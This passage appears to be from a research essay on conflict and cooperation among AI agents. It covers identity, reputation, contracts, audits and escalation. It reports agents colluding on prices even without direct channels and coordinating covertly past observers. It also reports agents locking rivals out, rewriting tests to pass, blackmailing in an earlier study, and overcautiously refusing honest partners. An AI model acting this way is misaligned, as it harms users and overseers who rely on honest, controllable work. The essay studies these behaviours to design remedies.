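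Such a record is useful only if the names in it are genuine. Work on standards for verifying them is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper that proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents. Booth continued this work in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

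Self-modifying agents make identity harder to establish. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that existing methods assume a fairly stable agent behind each name and do not deal with replaced code. An agent that rewrites its instructions after a bad encounter keeps its name and good record, although it may now behave differently. A verified identity would therefore have to cover the agent's current code and the person responsible for it. This would help a victim find someone to ask or hold responsible, but it would not prove that the agent is peaceful.

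Agents can also explain themselves to each other. Messages made war less common in Chupilkin's games, and many truces on Anthropic's server began when agents learned of each other's orders. But communication also lets agents collude. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny using the public listings.

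Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents can coordinate in ways that look like harmless interaction, even to an observer who sees everything they send.

### Making it safe to wait

An agent that would lose little from a miss can afford to wait for better evidence. One way to arrange this is to give each agent its own copy of the work and merge the copies only after they pass tests. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared this arrangement with a shared workspace, using Claude Sonnet 4.5:

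| Benchmark | One agent | Team in a shared workspace | Team in separate workspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite (writing Python libraries) | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

Separate workspaces gave the best score on both benchmarks, but they cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite. All the agents in a team worked for the same manager, so the improvement comes from preventing accidents.

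*Aegis OS* (2026) tested its system by having three coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, edit one file at the same time. The system preserved all three agents' changes, whereas only one agent's survived without it. It also compiled the merged code in a sandbox before changing any real files, and caught all ten conflicts in which one agent's change would have broken another's code. An agent whose work is intact has nothing to retaliate for, but the experiment did not measure suspicion or retaliation.

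Isolation has limits. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that nobody can make a separate copy of a live database or a running cluster of servers for every agent. Even when each agent has its own files, one may still read something that another is halfway through repairing. Isolation can also reduce useful cooperation. When Anthropic had teams of agents build a computer game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared a good deal of code and merged most of its changes.

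Isolating agents also cannot resolve a conflict between their orders. The three agents told to rewrite one web service in different languages could each have finished in a private copy, but someone would still have had to choose which version went live.

Limiting agents' permissions restricts what an attacker can do. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend two principles from ordinary computer security: least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires, and default-deny, which blocks everything that nobody has explicitly allowed. On Anthropic's server, agents could lock each other out because they had administrator rights. Without those rights, even an agent convinced that it was under attack could not have locked others out. However, default-deny also blocks peaceful strangers, so its rules cause false alarms unless somebody grants exceptions quickly.

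### Reputation, liability and appeal

Reputation can make an agent bear some of the loss from its own false alarms. If others can see that it attacks peaceful partners, they may refuse to deal with it.

Reputation deters theft only if the agent cannot easily start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses the choice between staying honest and stealing. If an agent stole $500 that a customer had entrusted to it, lost $300 of business while rebuilding its reputation and paid $1 for a new account, it would come out $199 ahead. If it also forfeited a $250 deposit, it would end up $51 behind. A deposit can therefore deter theft when reputation alone cannot, though it also keeps out honest newcomers who lack the money.

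The largest field test of an open reputation system has gone badly. ERC-8004 is a set of public registries on the blockchains Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, where anyone can register an agent or rate one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the registries from their launch in January 2026 to mid-May. People had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service. At least 98.7% of the ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

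Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as coordinated fakes by tracing the account that had first funded each one. Shared funding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since unrelated people may get their first funds from the same source. But ratings were cheap to fake, with a median fee of between $0.0027 and $0.055, and a single rating was typically enough to push an agent's average score above 90 out of 100.

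An attacker can use the same method to ruin an honest agent's score, even if the registry limits ratings to between 0 and 100. An agent with ten ratings averaging 95 drops to 86 after one rating of zero, and then needs four perfect ratings to get back to 90. Anyone who relied on such scores would raise false alarms about honest agents, and a rival could cause these for a few cents. Using the median rating instead of the average would force an attacker to supply about half of the ratings, but this is little obstacle when accounts are nearly free. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes tying an agent's record to evidence of its work and to the context in which it did that work, but does not test this.

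Reputation can work less well than hoped even when every record is true. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of supporting cooperation among six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In each game, an agent could gain by exploiting its partners. In the table, 0% is the result when every agent defects and 100% is the result when every agent cooperates.

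| Rule added to the games | All six models equally common | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the histories of past partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that plays on behalf of those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 80% | 100% |

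Models did worse when they had a longer history, even though it should help an agent tell an aggressor from someone who was punishing an aggressor. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. In their reasoning for 58% of their decisions under the reputation rules, they mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended or would do.

Contracts worked best, and they are also the closest of these rules to liability. Agents proposed payments tied to particular actions, voted on the proposals and then decided whether to accept the winner. A similar payment would change the first-strike game described earlier. Suppose an agent that attacks a restrained counterpart must pay it compensation L. A mistaken attack then loses 1 + L instead of 1, and a miss loses 8 − L instead of 8, because the victim receives the payment. The attack threshold rises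 from 1/9 to

(1 + L)/9,

or 44% when L is 3. If hostile agents are anonymous and never pay, only the first of these effects remains, and the threshold is 4/12, or 33%.

Liability of this kind requires someone to establish who struck first and collect the money. The games in *CoopEval* enforced every contract automatically, so they did not test either step. An agent could also provoke or stage an attack to claim compensation.

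One proposed countermeasure is an appeals process, which would give a wrongly blocked agent a way to correct the error. Anthropic says that agents currently have "no court to appeal to". The agent that blocked a counterpart might have to notify its owner and give a reason, and a third party could review the case. This would not help owners who never noticed the block or did not think it worth contesting. Hostile agents would also appeal, perhaps more persistently than honest ones.

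### Changing what selection rewards

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues also tested selection by simulating a population in which the models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps, as if users kept switching to whichever did best. Without any added rule, selection drove out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it instead drove out models that handled those rules badly, and cooperation rose almost to the maximum.

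The models stayed the same throughout, so this is evidence about customers replacing one model with another, not about training or self-modification. The agents also had an incentive to exploit each other, and none had to decide whether an ambiguous counterpart was hostile.

Forgiving agents can do poorly under such rules until selection removes the exploiters. In the contract games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first got only 56% of the gain from full cooperation, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. Claude's share rose to 80% after selection reduced the number of defectors.

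A developer can change the score directly. Scoring an agent on its own result instead of its lead over rivals removes the reward for damaging them. Adding part of the counterpart's result goes further. In the first-strike game, an attack on a peaceful counterpart takes 14 from it, and an agent that fails to attack a hostile one leaves the attacker 5 better off. If the developer adds a share w of the counterpart's result to the agent's score, the threshold becomes

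(1 + 14w)/(9 + 9w).

With w = 0.2, it rises from 11% to 35%.

Joint scoring has two weaknesses. It gives some weight to a thief's gains, so a hostile counterpart can exploit it. It also rewards collusion, because two sellers that fix prices both earn more. To prevent this, the score would have to include customers' losses.

In Long's 2019 thesis, simple learning agents in a game modelled on Hobbes's state of nature could vote to establish a "Sovereign", which then altered their rewards. Combining this with a method that made each agent take account of how its opponents learned led the agents to cooperate. The approach requires a sovereign that nobody can capture or deceive.

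The mix of partners in training and testing also matters. Li and colleagues' agents, which had learned to identify a traitor among their teammates, still worked well when everyone was loyal. Testing with only one kind of partner can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In the escape game run by Chen, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins per game with a reliable partner and Sonnet 4.6 earned 3.08. When the partner failed in the first two games, Gemini earned 1.92 and Sonnet earned 2.71.

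If only 2% of counterparts are hostile, a realistic training mix contains few attacks to learn from. A developer could instead train an agent on equal numbers of hostile and peaceful counterparts and then correct its estimates. In the missing-files example, the agent would learn to put the odds of hostility at 3 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 2/98 lowers the estimated probability to the correct 5.8%. This correction fails if the share of hostile agents changes or if real attackers behave differently from the simulated ones.

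### Auditing rejected counterparts

A developer has to find false alarms before penalising them. The developer could audit an agent's refusals by doing business with a random sample of the suppliers it refused, under conditions that limit losses. This would also restore the feedback that the agent cut off by refusing. The following invented figures show how the audit would work.

Suppose a purchasing agent again loses $500 to a fraud and earns $50 from an honest deal, which puts its threshold for refusing at 9.1%. Only 4% of suppliers are fraudulent, but two of the agent's first five are, which would happen to about one agent in 68. The agent concludes that 40% of suppliers are fraudulent and refuses the next 1,000. Without an audit, its estimate stays at 40%.

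The auditor picks 200 of the rejected suppliers at random and places a trial order with each, risking at most $50. Eight turn out to be fraudulent. Adding these results to the agent's own gives 10 frauds in 205 deals, or 4.9%, so the agent should resume trading. The sample is large enough to support this decision, since 8 frauds in 200 orders suggests a true rate of roughly 2% to 8%.

The developer can also use the audit to score the agent. If 4% of the 1,000 rejected suppliers were fraudulent, the refusals prevented 40 frauds and saved $20,000. They also turned away 960 honest suppliers, for a loss of $48,000. The policy therefore lost $28,000 overall, but a manager who saw only the fraud figures would have rewarded the agent for it.

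A swindler can defeat this audit by honouring small orders and stealing only large ones. If two in three swindlers did so, the audit would have caught only eight of 24, and the true fraud rate would be 12%, high enough to justify the agent's refusal. Auditors could reduce this problem by varying order sizes and hiding which orders are tests. They must also choose suppliers at random, because a sample of those that look most trustworthy would underestimate fraud.

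### Asking before acting

The remaining remedies change only what the agent does about its suspicions. The simplest is to ask the counterpart for an explanation. Suppose an agent has found its files missing and puts the probability of hostility at 5.8%, and that 90% of peaceful counterparts can give a plausible explanation, such as conflicting orders, but only 30% of hostile ones can. A plausible answer lowers the probability to 2%, and a failure to give one raises it to 30%.

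The first answer removes the reason for alarm, and the second justifies stronger precautions. But if attackers learn to give plausible explanations as often as everyone else, the answer no longer changes the probability that the counterpart is hostile. The agent should therefore ask for something it can check, such as the counterpart's written instructions or the name of its owner.

An agent can also refer the matter to a human or another independent authority. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this on eight models with programming problems whose automatic checks were faulty. Agents could cheat by writing in the expected answers or altering the tests, and did so in 23.6% of runs. The rate fell to 15.0% when they had a tool for reporting the fault, and to 9.7% when they had a written policy against cheating. With both, it fell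 to 5.3%, and six of the eight models stopped cheating. In an earlier experiment by Gomez, a reporting channel reduced the rate of blackmail by AI models from 38.73% to 1.21%.

These results suggest that agents misbehave less when they have an acceptable alternative, which may also apply to an agent whose work keeps being undone. However, the obstacle in the programming experiment was a broken test rather than another agent. Gomez also provided the reporting tool only on problems that had a fault, so the experiment does not show how often agents would report a harmless agent. With several agents present, one might report its rivals just to remove them.

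Human review may also be too slow. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each report can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, while a few hundred agents could file thousands. Agents do not necessarily hold back when a resource is limited. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents flooded a shared job queue, which in one run received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Automatically suspending an accused agent during the wait lets a hostile agent stop a rival by accusing it, while taking no action lets a real attacker carry on. Where the system allows it, letting both sides continue in separate copies avoids rewarding either.

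An agent that must act before an answer arrives can start with a reversible step. Suspending a rival's process does less harm than deleting it if the suspicion proves wrong. Some Mythos agents on Anthropic's server locked their rivals out and later made peace, which was possible only because they could restore access. A patient attacker can exploit a graduated response by keeping each act too small to trigger the next step, so the agent should count the total damage from each counterpart as well as the latest incident.

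Agents also need to trust some sources more than others. Anthropic compares this to courts, which give less weight to witnesses who have something to gain but protect a lone witness. An agent might similarly believe the server's log over a rival's account, and treat an accusation as a reason to check rather than as proof. Agents still need this judgement even if they can check everything. Chen argues that compulsory checking can make a system worse where delay is harmful, as it was in the escape game.

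### A protocol for measuring suspicion

An experiment could show whether any of these remedies changes belief, caution or aggression, provided it measured all three separately. The proposed design below combines methods from several of the studies already described.

The experimenter creates a set of incidents whose true causes are known, such as missing files, gives every agent the same evidence, and varies the base rate and the losses independently. An agent's estimate should change with the base rate but stay the same when only the losses change. In the missing-files example, raising the base rate from 2% to 20% raises the correct estimate from 5.8% to 43%. An agent that loses 100 units from a miss and 5 from a false alarm should respond at either base rate, but if a false alarm loses 10, it should respond only at the higher one.

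Asking an agent how suspicious it is may change what it does. Experimenters can avoid this by making two copies of the agent at the same moment, questioning one and letting the other act. The acting copy needs a full range of options, including asking a question, making a backup, reporting the incident, blocking the counterpart and attacking it. In some trials, the experimenter should provide proof that the counterpart is peaceful.

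Two existing designs would help separate suspicion from related traits. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) varies a counterpart's reputation independently of how it plays over 20 rounds. *SODE* (2026) compares agents whose choices will be seen by future partners with agents that act anonymously, which would reveal whether an agent is peaceful only when it expects to be observed. Chen's comparison of an agent with a copy that has no memory would separate general caution from a reaction to past events.

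The experimenter then runs selection over many generations in four sets of populations, copying the prompts of the most successful agents in three sets and of random agents in the fourth, as a control. Success means the agent's own result in the first set, its lead over rivals in the second, and its own result minus a penalty for audited false alarms in the third. The estimates must not affect which agents the experimenter copies, or the experiment would be selecting for accuracy. Each set needs many separate populations, because the agents in one population may all descend from a single founder, as they usually did in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

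Finally, the experimenter repeats the original measurements with new incidents and compares the results:

| What selection changed | Estimates of hostility | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | As accurate as before | The agent responds at lower estimates |
| Judgement bias | Above the true rate | The agent responds at the same estimates as before |
| Ability to detect threats | Higher for hostile counterparts, lower for peaceful ones | The agent makes fewer errors of both kinds |
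| Aggression | As accurate as before | The agent attacks when a precaution would do, or after proof of peace |

More than one of these changes could occur at once. For example, an agent might start to overestimate hostility and also respond at lower estimates of it than before. The random-copying populations would show how much of each change came from the way the model rewrites prompts.
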